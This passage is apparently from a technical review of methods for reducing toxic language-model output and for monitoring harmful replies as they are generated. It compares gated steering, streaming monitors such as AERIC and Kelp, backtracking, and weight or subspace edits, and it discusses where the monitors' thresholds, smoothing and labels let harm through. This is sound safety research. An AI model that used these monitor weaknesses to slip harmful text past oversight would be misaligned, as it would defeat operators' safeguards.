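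| Gates | Gemma-3 4B, CAST | Gemma-3 4B, DSAS | Qwen-3 1.7B, CAST | Qwen-3 1.7B, DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token gate only | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| With fixed gate | 2.78 | 2.06 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| With range test | 4.52 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| With fixed gate and range test | 4.38 | 2.40 | 2.86 | 2.76 |
| With moving gate | 3.06 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| With fixed and moving gates (GAPS) | 2.14 | 0.48 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

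(All figures are toxicity rates in per cent. Without steering, the rates were 6.52% for Gemma and 6.42% for Qwen.)

The best result is for Gemma with DSAS, where adding the two gates cut toxicity from 3.52% to 0.48%. Each rate is based on 5,000 continuations, so the number of toxic texts fell from 176 to 24, which is too large a drop to be due to chance.

On Qwen with DSAS, 1.86% of texts (93) are toxic with the moving gate alone, compared with 2.32% (116) with both gates. Even if all the continuations were independent, this gap of 23 texts would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and continuations of the same prompt are not independent. With CAST, the two versions are practically equal. Adding the fixed gate to the moving gate therefore has no clear benefit or harm on Qwen.

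Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the moving gate, which fits the results on Qwen better than those on Gemma. On Gemma, the fixed gate alone gives slightly lower toxicity than the moving gate alone when used with CAST, and it alone achieves nearly half of the total reduction when used with DSAS.

The moving gate beats the range test in all four columns, as it did in the four experiments on removing concepts. The range test cut toxicity from 4.06% to 2.60% on Qwen with DSAS, which is hard to interpret because a test that admits almost every value should change very little. Perhaps many values during generation fall outside the ranges measured on the training prompts. The reported rates may also be sensitive to which strengths the team tried, because a method that slightly exceeds a limit at one strength has to use the next lower one.

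The team chose the limit of 7σ0 on the same Gemma and DSAS setting that produced the 0.48%. This could have made the result look better than it is, but the other limits it tried, from 5σ0 to 9σ0, gave rates between 0.40% and 0.70%, well below the 1.26% of the moving gate alone. With 5,000 examples per class, even 9σ0 excludes only AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.55, so the experiments do not show how GAPS would perform if it steered only strongly informative neurons.

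Steering at layer 18 gave the same ranking of methods. Both layers are near the middle of these models, and neither experiment steered several layers at once, although DSAS can. The team did not test larger models. Every test prompt was already toxic, so the results do not cover cases where a model drifts from a harmless prompt into abuse.

### One neuron at a time

A single neuron is usually a poor detector. Haider and colleagues compared the values of single neurons in Llama 3.2 3B for pairs of emotions. The overlap was above 75% in 42% of the comparisons and below 25% in only 4%, although they describe the overlap between concepts as limited.

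For weak neurons, the moving gate is only slightly better than chance. If a neuron only just passes the fixed gate in the toxicity experiments and has equal spreads in both classes, its value falls on the toxic side of the midpoint for 53% of toxic examples and 47% of non-toxic ones. Even a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 falls on the toxic side for 28% of non-toxic examples. The moving gate will therefore select many neurons to push even in harmless text, so the token gate g(h) has to provide most of the protection.

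The ablation does not include a mask that switches off about half the neurons at random, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right neurons. A random mask would also weaken the push and change its direction from token to token. The moving gate's advantage over the range test suggests that the choice matters, but the range test leaves nearly all neurons on, so this comparison doesn't control for the number of neurons switched off.

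Some separate evidence favours value-dependent gates over fixed ones. In 2025 experiments by Fereidouni and colleagues, the histogram method scaled each neuron down according to how typical its current value was of the unwanted concept, while AurA scaled it by a constant. Erasing news topics from Gemma-2 2B raised perplexity by 0.39 with the histogram method and by 2.13 with AurA. The histogram method was also more selective, reducing accuracy on the erased topic by 35 percentage points more than on the others, compared with 11 points for AurA.

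Judging neurons separately also misses information in their combination. Suppose two neurons rise and fall together over a wide range, but the first is slightly higher than the second in toxic text and slightly lower in non-toxic text. Each neuron alone has an AUROC near 0.5, so the fixed gate would discard both, even though their difference separates the classes perfectly. SASA's vector can use such a pattern because its covariance matrix records how entries vary together, while GAPS can use it only through the token gate.

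Neurons may not be the right units to judge. The same hidden state can be described with rotated axes, where each coordinate mixes many neurons. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the original axes are special. They matched each neuron in one model to the neuron in another whose values on the same sentences correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference appeared in all 12 pairs of models, which included small Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models. This suggests that single neurons carry only slightly more meaning than arbitrary directions. Running GAPS on rotated hidden states would show whether its gains depend on using neurons or whether any division of the state into separately gated parts would work.

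### Effects on harmless text

Fereidouni and colleagues want their gates to leave harmless text unchanged. They inferred the gates' effect on such text from Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU, and did not count how often the gates acted on it. In the best run on Gemma, perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.54 and the probability of the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 to 0.569. On Qwen, the moving gate with DSAS raised perplexity from 13.43 to 14.08 and left the MMLU probability almost unchanged.

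Every method, including those based on CAST, changed perplexity on Wikipedia sentences compared with no steering. CAST's on/off gate adds nothing when it is closed, so it must have opened on some of those sentences.

The size of the change in perplexity does not measure how often this happened. With DSAS and the moving gate, Gemma's perplexity fell to 15.29, below the unaltered model's, perhaps because the non-toxic examples are ordinary web prose and steering towards them made similar prose more likely. Perplexity is an average, so such improvements can offset damage to other text. Encyclopaedia sentences and exam questions also contain few insults, quotations of abuse or angry but legitimate complaints, the harmless texts most likely to have toxic-looking values in many neurons at once.

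## AERIC: predicting harmful text before it appears and stopping the output

*AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor that raises an alarm when a reply seems about to become harmful. Unlike the methods described so far, the monitor does not change what the model writes, and the operator decides whether to stop the output or do something else. It mainly targets replies that do harm without offensive words, such as polite encouragement of self-harm or unsafe medical advice. These harms go beyond toxic language, but the same technique could detect a reply that is turning abusive.

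### Three scores from states the model has already computed

At each step, AERIC can use the generator's current hidden state, a summary of the prompt's hidden states saved before the reply began, and its own earlier scores. It may not run the generator an extra time or call another model, which rules out SASA's look-ahead.

AERIC takes the hidden states from the eighth layer from the end and uses fixed matrices to reduce each one to 128 numbers. It then computes three linear scores, each with 128 weights and a bias, so it has only 387 trained parameters.

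The hazard score, f, estimates whether harm is about to begin. Its training data come from FineHarm, a collection of replies with word-level labels that Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) published in *From Judgment to Interference*. If harm begins at token o, the label for token t is 1 when

0 ≤ o − t ≤ 16

and 0 otherwise. In a reply that becomes harmful at token 40, tokens 24 to 40 have the label 1. The innocent opening has the label 0, whereas an ordinary classifier would treat the whole reply as harmful. By this formula the tokens after 40 also have the label 0, so the hazard score could fall once a reply is openly harmful.

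The support score, c, measures evidence that the reply is safe. Its positive examples are safe advice and harmless replies to harmful prompts, and its negative examples are text just before or after harm begins. AERIC subtracts this score, which should prevent some alarms on emotionally intense but supportive replies. The total should still stay high in openly harmful text, where support is low.

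The drift score, r, is meant to show whether a reply is moving away from safe replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the prompt summary p from the current state h:

r = w·(h − p) + b

AERIC's training data pairs safe and unsafe replies to 981 prompts from Anthropic's published dialogue data. Training minimises max(0, 1 − r_unsafe + r_safe), where r_unsafe and r_safe are the scores of the two replies. This loss is zero only when the unsafe reply scores at least 1 higher than the safe one. If the unsafe reply scores 0.4 and the safe one 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.7.

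The prompt summary has no effect on this training, because it cancels within each pair:

r_unsafe − r_safe = w·(h_unsafe − p) − w·(h_safe − p) = w·(h_unsafe − h_safe)

Training therefore finds an ordinary direction from safe to unsafe replies. During generation, subtracting p shifts the score of every token in a reply by the same amount, which is equivalent to giving each prompt its own threshold. Training does nothing to make this threshold a good one, and the paper's ablation does not test the direction without subtracting p.

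The combined score is

g = f − α·c + β·r

The researchers chose α and β from a short list of values by AUROC on development data. Because all three scores are linear, g is also a linear function of the current state, plus a constant for each prompt. AERIC therefore runs as a single linear probe, and the three scores serve to train it on three kinds of data.

### Smoothing out single spikes

AERIC does not compare g with a threshold directly. It keeps a moving average,

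m_t = 0.3·g_t + 0.7·m_(t−1)

and raises an alarm when m reaches the threshold τ. For Qwen3-8B, τ is 1.39. The example below starts from an average of zero and compares a single high score with a lower but sustained rise.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike, g | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single spike, m | 0 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Sustained rise, g | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
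| Sustained rise, m | 0 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.31 | 1.52 |

The spike is twice as high as the sustained scores but never triggers an alarm, while the sustained rise triggers one at the fifth token. Starting from zero, a single token would need a score of 4.65 to trigger an alarm.

This delay matters little for bad advice that develops over several sentences, but more for abuse, where a single slur can cause harm. In the earlier example that begins "she's full", the only token before the profanity is "of", so the average has only one step to rise.

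Raising the weight of the newest score from 0.1 to 0.7 changed AUROC by at most 0.01. But that test used finished replies, so it does not show how smoothing affects the timing of alarms.

### Ranking finished replies

The main accuracy tests used two existing datasets. DiaSafety has 1,094 test examples of dialogue whose safety often depends on context, and Harmful Advice has 550 examples of safe and unsafe advice. The table gives AUROC for AERIC, versions of it that use fewer scores, and two separate safety classifiers.

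| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard score only, Qwen3-8B | 0.6839 | 0.6873 |
| Hazard and support scores, Qwen3-8B | 0.6993 | 0.8430 |
| AERIC, Qwen3-8B | 0.7143 | 0.8582 |
| AERIC, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.7181 | 0.8287 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.6830 | 0.8219 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.6855 | 0.6784 |

AERIC leads narrowly on both datasets. On DiaSafety, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.684 to 0.743 for AERIC with Qwen3-8B and 0.651 to 0.713 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. WildGuard produced only yes-or-no labels in this test, which limits how well it can rank replies.

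On its own, the hazard score, which is designed to predict harm, matches Qwen3Guard-Stream on DiaSafety but does much worse than it on Harmful Advice, so it does not explain AERIC's lead. The support score provides most of the gain on Harmful Advice. Some of its training data came from sources of safe advice, so it may partly be recognising good advice.

These figures also measure detection in finished replies rather than prediction, because they use the moving average at the end of each reply. The last ten tokens carry 97% of the weight in that average, so AERIC's score depends mostly on how the reply ends. The replies came from the datasets, so the hidden states are from a model processing text it did not generate.

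### Alarms during generation

A second experiment tested AERIC while models were writing. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 584 from SocialHarmBench, and the researchers recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. They ran WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which normally judge complete replies, on the unfinished reply every eight tokens. The table gives the percentage of replies that triggered an alarm.

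| Prompts and generator | AERIC, 8 tokens | AERIC, 64 tokens | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 64 tokens | WildGuard, 64 tokens | ShieldGemma, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen | 57.5 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 21.9 |
| HarmBench, Gemma | 34.4 | 46.6 | 32.8 | 37.5 | 20.9 |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen | 63.5 | 68.5 | 7.2 | 12.0 | 20.4 |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma | 67.6 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 12.0 |

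AERIC's large lead is hard to interpret because the monitors were not set to be equally strict. The researchers chose AERIC's threshold on separate calibration data, to catch as many harmful replies as possible within 16 tokens while flagging at most 10% of safe ones. The other monitors used their built-in verdicts. Both sets of prompts contain only harmful requests, so a monitor that flagged every reply would score 100%.

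The appendices report AERIC's false-alarm rate only on the calibration text (10.0% with Qwen and 9.5% with Gemma) and report none for the other monitors. A fair comparison would set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless replies. Lowering AERIC's false-alarm limit from 10% to 5% reduced the share of harmful calibration replies it caught within 16 tokens from 90% to 77% with Qwen and from 79% to 68% with Gemma. The paper does not report HarmBench results at the 5% limit.

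The threshold also performs differently on new text. With Qwen, AERIC flagged 90% of harmful calibration replies within 16 tokens, but only 59% of HarmBench replies in the same span. Its false-alarm rate could change too.

Some of AERIC's alarms may have fired on refusals. The researchers instructed the generators to answer directly without refusing, but they do not report how often the generators complied. In the table's HarmBench results, Qwen3Guard-Stream and WildGuard each flagged less than half as many of Qwen's replies as of Gemma's, as we would expect if Qwen refused more often, but AERIC flagged more of Qwen's than of Gemma's. This is only a hint, because ShieldGemma's figures do not show the same difference between the generators. Labelling the replies would show whether AERIC flagged refusals.

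Most of AERIC's alarms came too early to reflect drift within the reply. Between 74% and 93% of its alarms in the first 64 tokens came in the first eight. AERIC was probably responding to the request, which a prompt check could also catch. Qwen3Guard-Stream has a separate classifier for prompts, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B version an F1 score of at least 98.9% on HarmBench prompts. The comparison with AERIC appears to count only Qwen3Guard-Stream's classifications of replies.

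AERIC's speed advantage is much clearer. On 63 harmful prompts, with up to 64 tokens per reply, it increased average generation time by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, 158.73% for ShieldGemma and 216.74% for WildGuard. All ran on a single graphics processor. A second processor could hide much of the delay from a separate model, but the operator would have to pay for it.

### Other monitors that read the generator's states

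*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small classifier to the generator's last layer, beside the matrix that produces the logits, and trains it with labels for both tokens and sentences. The classifier takes less than a millisecond to run and has about 99% fewer parameters than LlamaGuard, a widely used separate safety model.

Kelp, from a team at Alibaba, replaces the fixed moving average with a learned one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, update a memory s at each token:

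s_new = (1 − z)·s_old + z·candidate

The candidate combines the current hidden state with parts of the old memory, and a small network sets z separately for each entry of s. AERIC's equivalent of z is always 0.3, but this network can set z to 0.9 so that strong evidence overwrites the memory almost immediately, or to 0.1 so that weak evidence changes it only slightly.

Kelp needs labels only for whole replies. It is trained to give the last ten tokens the reply's label and to rate the first ten as harmless. Other terms in the training loss penalize risk estimates that change often or fall after rising. The rule for the first ten tokens should reduce premature alarms, but when a reply opens with an insult, it wrongly trains Kelp to rate the insult as harmless.

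Kelp's experiments show that a detector can score well on finished text but much worse when any token can trigger an alarm. Without the additional training terms, Kelp's F1 score on one dataset was 0.843 when only the last token's verdict counted and 0.509 when any token could trigger an alarm. With those terms, the any-token score rose to 0.833. In the same tests, ShieldHead's score fell from 0.585 to 0.331, although these measurements come from a competitor. AERIC's AUROC figures use only the final score, so they don't show how well it performs when any token can trigger an alarm.

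The team also objects that most monitors are tested on old replies from other models, as AERIC was on DiaSafety. It built a benchmark of 268,000 replies written by the ten models the monitors were meant to protect. A version of Kelp trained on replies from Qwen3-14B worked almost as well on Qwen3-8B as one trained on Qwen3-8B's own replies, but training on Llama replies worked noticeably worse. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or 1.9%, to the time taken to generate a 1,024-token reply.

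*Speculative Probing* (2026) falls between these monitors and a full second model. Some recent models include an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. The method reuses this layer as a monitor and trains only 16,000 to 20,000 parameters per task. It needs a little more computation than a probe, but it can combine information from across the text instead of using only the last token's state.

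### Monitors that run a second model

A separate monitor model processes the generator's text and uses its own hidden states rather than the generator's. It can therefore work with any generator, including one whose hidden states are inaccessible, but the operator has to run both models.

The Streaming Content Monitor is a fully retrained Qwen2.5 model, in versions from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li, Sheng and colleagues built both the monitor and FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 labelled replies. They had a language model mark harmful sentences, then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. This excludes words such as "the" and "of", but still includes harmless nouns that appear in insulting sentences. AERIC's hazard score is based on this rough definition of where harm begins.

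The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision, the share of stopped replies that were harmful, rose from about 0.84 to 0.98. Recall, the share of harmful replies that were stopped, fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count of flagged tokens never goes down, so isolated mistakes add up over a long reply, whereas their effect gradually fades in AERIC's moving average.

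On FineHarm's test set, the 7-billion-parameter version of the Streaming Content Monitor reached an average F1 score of 97.5% over harmful and harmless replies. A model of the same size trained only on complete replies scored 78.6% when judging partial ones. The monitor decided after seeing 18% of a reply on average. In one example, it focused on the word "However" in a text that first called poaching illegal and then gave instructions for it.

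Qwen3Guard-Stream uses a stricter definition of when harm begins. To label a training reply, its developers cut it off after each token and had several models write continuations. A token marks the start of harm if at least 85% of the completed replies are unsafe or controversial and a language model also judges the text so far to be unsafe. The second condition excludes harmless openings that models tend to continue with unsafe or controversial text. It also trains Qwen3Guard-Stream to flag harm only once it is present, which is a disadvantage when detectors are compared on how early they raise an alarm.

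Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial, to avoid reacting to a single token. In about 86% of 813 replies, its first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no token labels. It takes the hidden states of a safety model built to judge complete text and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a long list of features, most of them zero. It selects the 32 features that best distinguish unsafe from safe examples and stops generation when a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. The method also worked on plain Qwen3-8B, with F1 scores between 80% and 85%, so it could in principle be applied to a generator's own states.

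NExT-Guard's average F1 score on replies was 84.3%, against 77.0% for the best rival that judges text as it appears. Almost all of this lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and no rival passed 64%. On BeaverTails, it scored lower than Qwen3Guard-Stream. The team selected features using safe and unsafe examples from public safety benchmarks, so those features may match SafeRLHF's definition of harm unusually well.

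Fang and colleagues also had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to fire before that token, which the team interprets as overreaction to keywords. AERIC, however, is meant to fire before the first harmful token. Early alarms on harmful replies don't show that a monitor is predicting harm, because a monitor that fires early on everything would also produce them. To show prediction, the monitor must also stay silent on similar replies that remain harmless.

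*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a more recent monitor based on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, classifies the text after every token in a single pass. Its instructions define refusals as safe, but replies that refuse and then comply as unsafe. A monitor that fires within eight tokens usually cannot distinguish the two.

### After the alarm

The simplest response to a flagged reply is to stop the output. When Li, Wu and colleagues replaced every reply that Kelp flagged with a standard refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 16.5% to 2.0%. A general helpfulness score fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. But if the user is reading the reply as it appears, stopping leaves an unfinished sentence on the screen. The AERIC paper leaves open what to do when harmful text is predicted.

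An alarm could instead switch on a steering vector, as in CAST, or make the decoding program choose a different next token. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) takes the second approach. Like SASA, it scores the hidden state that each candidate token would produce. To save time, it predicts those states with a small added network instead of running the whole model. Neither steering nor choosing a different token can remove an insult that has already appeared.

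*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses backtracking. After each token, the method averages the predictions of probes on 24 attention heads to estimate the probability that the answer has gone wrong. If that probability passes a threshold, it deletes the last ten tokens and generates the rest of the answer again with steering, which is stronger when the probability is higher. It can backtrack only once per answer.

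They tested it mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on six multiple-choice datasets. The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones:

| Method on Llama 2 7B Chat | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50 |
| Steering after an alarm, without going back | 62.11 |
| Constant steering (ITI) | 76.11 |
| Going back ten tokens and steering | 80.56 |
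| Going back to the start and steering | 81.60 |

Steering after an alarm without backtracking was worse than doing nothing, which supports the argument that steering at that point often comes too late. The benefit of the alarm itself is less certain, because the score was still 78.16 with the threshold at zero, where every answer triggers backtracking. At the threshold used in the table, about three quarters of the alarms came within the first ten tokens, so the method usually restarted the whole answer. The results therefore provide more evidence about steering from the beginning than about repairing a text halfway through.

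Backtracking would work well for toxic drift. The monitor could delete a profanity after it appears, so it would not have to predict one from "she's full of". The system would have to hold back the last ten tokens from the user, a delay of about 0.2 seconds at Qwen3-8B's speed in the AERIC tests. A false alarm would usually cause a short pause and some rewording instead of the loss of the whole answer.

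*CARE*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, combines a separate safety model with a similar rollback. The generator then reviews and revises its own text. Cheng and colleagues ran one experiment on RealToxicityPrompts, in which they steered the model towards toxic text to show that the method could be misused. The success rate rose from 42.0% to 46.4%. They did not test whether backtracking makes text less toxic.

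## Methods that edit every step without a detector

A gate or monitor can fail to detect that a reply is turning abusive. One alternative is to apply the same edit to the hidden state at every step, whatever the text. This avoids missed detections and requires no threshold, but it also edits text that would not have been toxic.

The clearest case is subspace projection, the method by which Singh and colleagues shrink the last hidden state along directions that favour toxic words.

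### Finding the toxic directions

The method needs examples of the model choosing toxic words. Singh and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.5, let the model continue each one, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. They then deleted one token at a time, scored the text again, and counted a token as toxic if deleting it lowered the score by at least 0.5. For example, a profanity counts as toxic if the continuation scores 0.93 with it and 0.05 without it, a drop of 0.88.

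This test misses repeated abuse. If a continuation with two insults scores 0.99, deleting either insult may still leave a score of 0.97, so the test counts neither. The examples therefore come mostly from continuations that a single word makes toxic, even though the team scores whole continuations because toxicity often depends on context. Varying the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.8 changed the final toxicity score by at most 0.3 percentage points.

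For each toxic token y, the next step takes the hidden state h from which the model chose that token, and asks which change to h would most increase the token's probability. If w_v is the output vector of token v, so that its logit is w_v·h, then

log P(y) = w_y·h − log Σ exp(w_v·h)

and the gradient with respect to h is

g = w_y − Σ P(v) w_v

The gradient g points from the average of the words the model expected towards the toxic word. A small move along g is certain to make the toxic word more likely. This is the team's answer to the objection that probes predict toxic text without identifying what causes it.

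They scale every gradient to length 1, stack them as the rows of a matrix, and compute the matrix's singular value decomposition. This yields perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the gradients' total squared length each accounts for. They use the first 1,024 directions as the columns of a matrix V.

### Shrinking the state along them

During generation, the method replaces each last-layer state h with

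h − βVVᵀh

VVᵀh is the part of h that lies within the toxic directions, and β sets how much of it to remove. Suppose the only toxic direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and β is 0.5. The state (5, 0) has a component of 3 along v, so VVᵀh is 3v = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting half of this gives the new state (4.1, −1.2), whose component along v is 1.5. The state (−4, 3) has no component along v, so it doesn't change.

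Singh and colleagues tested the method on the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, with continuations of 20 tokens, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | β | Toxicity, unaltered (%) | Toxicity, projection (%) | Perplexity, unaltered | Perplexity, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 50.39 | 31.39 | 7.71 | 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.6 | 39.29 | 25.94 | 8.96 | 12.18 |
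| GPT-J-6B | 0.3 | 50.89 | 36.21 | 13.35 | 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1 | 54.25 | 53.93 | 30.01 | 30.16 |

The number of directions is a likelier cause of the failure on GPT-2 Medium than the team's explanation, the limited capacity of small models. GPT-2 Medium's hidden state has 1,024 entries, so 1,024 perpendicular directions span the entire space and VVᵀh equals h. With β = 0.1, the edit multiplies every state by 0.9, which cannot change how the model ranks the next tokens. In the same tests, the small model did respond to another edit, DeTox, which removes a toxic subspace from the model's weights and cut its toxicity to 24.49%.

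On Mistral-7B, stronger projection steadily lowered toxicity, but perplexity rose sharply once β reached about 0.7. Editing early or middle layers had little effect on toxicity. Spreading smaller edits over layers 15 to 31 gave slightly higher toxicity than editing the last layer alone (32.73%) but lower perplexity (8.49).

The projection added 0.00049 seconds per token on Mistral-7B, about 3%. Even that is avoidable. If W is the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, then

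W(h − βVVᵀh) = (W − βWVVᵀ)h

so a developer could compute the matrix in brackets once, store it in place of W, and run the model as usual.

EigenShift, from *Redefining Experts* by Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, decomposes W into directions, each with a singular value that sets how strongly it affects the logits. It picks the directions along which the states behind toxic words have the highest average component relative to the states behind other words, and multiplies their singular values by a factor α below 1. This has the same effect as removing a share 1 − α of the state's component along each chosen direction, so EigenShift and subspace projection are the same edit with different choices of direction.

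On LLaMA-2 7B, EigenShift cut the toxicity rate from 11.13% to 4.71% when it removed 1,024 of the 4,096 directions completely (α = 0), but perplexity rose from 6.23 to 9.84. The true reduction is probably closer to half than the reported 57%, because the unaltered model's toxicity rate seems to have been overestimated. Damping just five directions by a tenth should do almost nothing, and it left perplexity unchanged, yet measured toxicity still fell to 9.28%. EigenShift also worked on larger models. On LLaMA 70B, toxicity fell from 11.20% to 5.50%, while perplexity rose only from 4.49 to 4.70.

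### How far the projection does a gate's work

For a single toxic direction v, the projection subtracts β(v·h)v from the hidden state h. This has the form of gated steering, with the state's component along v, v·h, as the score. The edit therefore scales with the state's toxic component without needing a trained detector. Singh and colleagues prove that a state with no component in the toxic directions keeps the same logits.

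Few real states can meet that condition. Mistral-7B's hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the toxic subspace takes up a quarter of the dimensions. A state pointing in a random direction has about a quarter of its squared length in that subspace, and with β = 0.5 the edit moves it by about a quarter of its length. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 9.19, which confirms that the edit affects harmless text too. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and reading benchmarks barely changed, from 69.6% to 70.0%, but those benchmarks only require the model to choose between given answers.

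The projection also shrinks positive and negative components alike. A component of −3 along a slur's direction makes the slur less likely relative to other words, so halving it to −1.5 makes the slur more likely. A gate trained on toxic and non-toxic text would be nearly closed for such a state. Shrinking only positive components would fix this for a single direction, but the directions from a singular value decomposition have arbitrary signs, so the method would first have to determine which sign corresponds to toxic text for each one.

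Harmless text is harder to handle when it really has a large toxic component because the right next word is one that classifiers count as toxic. In an example from Shaik and colleagues, the unaltered model continues a sentence about an alleged ringleader by saying that the group allegedly raped a 15-year-old girl. With EigenShift, the men "were allegedly involved in the assault" of the girl. The original was an ordinary crime report and the edited version is vaguer about the crime, though the team presents the change as a success. The projection cannot distinguish a news report from abuse, because it responds only to how strongly the hidden state favours the word. A detector that used the whole state might learn to make that distinction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of suppressing appropriate language but did not test for it.

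### Neurons that detect and neurons that cause

AurA, the best-known permanent edit to single neurons, damps each neuron according to its AUROC. Its developers computed each AUROC from 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, using the neuron's highest value in each sentence as its score. The scaling can be built into the weights by multiplying one row of a weight matrix and one bias for each neuron.

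Damping neurons worked better than setting them to zero. Zeroing a small number of the top neurons reduced toxicity a little, but zeroing more than about 2,000 in MPT-7B raised both perplexity and toxicity. *Whispering Experts* reports that on Mistral-7B, AurA cut an aggregate toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.173, while perplexity rose from 6.24 to 6.96. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) later applied the same rule to models that take images as well as text, and reported that the share of harmful replies fell from 45.0% to 4.5%.

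Shaik and colleagues object that AurA does not separate neurons that may help the model recognise toxicity from those that may help produce it, because both kinds can have a high AUROC. Suppose one neuron responds to insults in the prompt, and later layers use it to write a calm reply. That neuron would distinguish toxic sentences very well, but damping it could make the model's replies worse.

They also found that single neurons are weak detectors. In Llama 3.1, 18.6% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.50, the level at which AurA starts to act, but only 7.1% exceeded 0.55. AurA limits the damage by changing the weak detectors very little. For example, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.52 keeps 96% of its output.

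The AurA experiments partly answer the main objection. Damping randomly chosen neurons instead raised perplexity and hardly changed toxicity. The neurons with high AUROC therefore affect toxic output as a group, although some of them may only detect toxicity. EigenShift also selects its directions by how they differ between toxic and non-toxic examples, which is evidence of association. But it has a stronger claim to act on causes because it intervenes in the output matrix. Directions there affect only the choice of the next token, so damping them cannot disturb any recognition of toxicity in earlier layers.

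In the direct comparison by Shaik and colleagues, neither method was consistently better. On LLaMA-2, AurA had lower toxicity than EigenShift (3.59% against 4.71%) but almost twice the perplexity (19.3 against 9.84). On Mistral-7B, AurA had higher toxicity (6.75% against 4.65%) but lower perplexity (8.26 against 9.89). The LLaMA-2 result depends on how Shaik and colleagues, who developed EigenShift, ran AurA, since AurA's own developers measured a perplexity rise only from 5.98 to 7.96. A combined score that Shaik and colleagues devised puts AurA ahead on one model, MPT-7B, but this appears to be due to an arithmetic error. Their table lists AurA's toxicity reduction from 11.13% to 2.83% as 99.75%, when it is 75%. With the correct figure, EigenShift leads on MPT-7B too.

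### Choosing attention heads by a causal score

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to select attention heads directly for their causal effect on toxicity. They rank the heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that a text would be toxic with a given feature and non-toxic without it. If, out of 100 texts, 30 would be toxic either way, 50 would be non-toxic either way, and 20 would be toxic only with the feature, the probability is 0.2. A feature that merely accompanies toxicity would score zero, because removing it would not change whether any text is toxic.

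Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from ordinary labelled examples. A linear model predicts toxicity from a head's output and a 32-number summary of all the heads, which represents shared influences such as topic and style. Heads score higher if they still help the prediction after the linear model accounts for those influences. The score is still based on correlation, and the correction for shared influences is only as good as the summary. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim to have fully identified causes.

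The method then steers the selected heads at every step, as Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) does, by adding the average difference between non-toxic and toxic examples. Choosing heads by causal score instead of probe accuracy gave lower toxicity in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. On Llama 3 8B with ToxiGen prompts, the average toxicity score was 0.250 without steering, 0.208 with heads chosen by probe accuracy and 0.183 with heads chosen by causal score. People who rated 60 outputs per method put the toxic share at 0.240, 0.203 and 0.184, respectively. The last two shares differ by about one text in 60, so the human ratings support steering in general more than they support the causal selection.

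CausalDetox can also adapt the vector to the input, because a threat and a stereotype may need different corrections. It finds the labelled examples whose hidden states most resemble the current one, averages their toxic-to-non-toxic differences with more weight on the closest, and mixes in a quarter of the overall average. The evidence for adapting the vector is weak. Using 256 neighbours lowered toxicity slightly, from 0.183 with the fixed vector to 0.173, but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. Using 64 neighbours, which makes the vector more specific to the input, raised toxicity to 0.236. Searching for neighbours also slows generation.

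Editing half as many heads as in the main ToxiGen test lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51.4% to 48.4%.

### Edits with a condition built in

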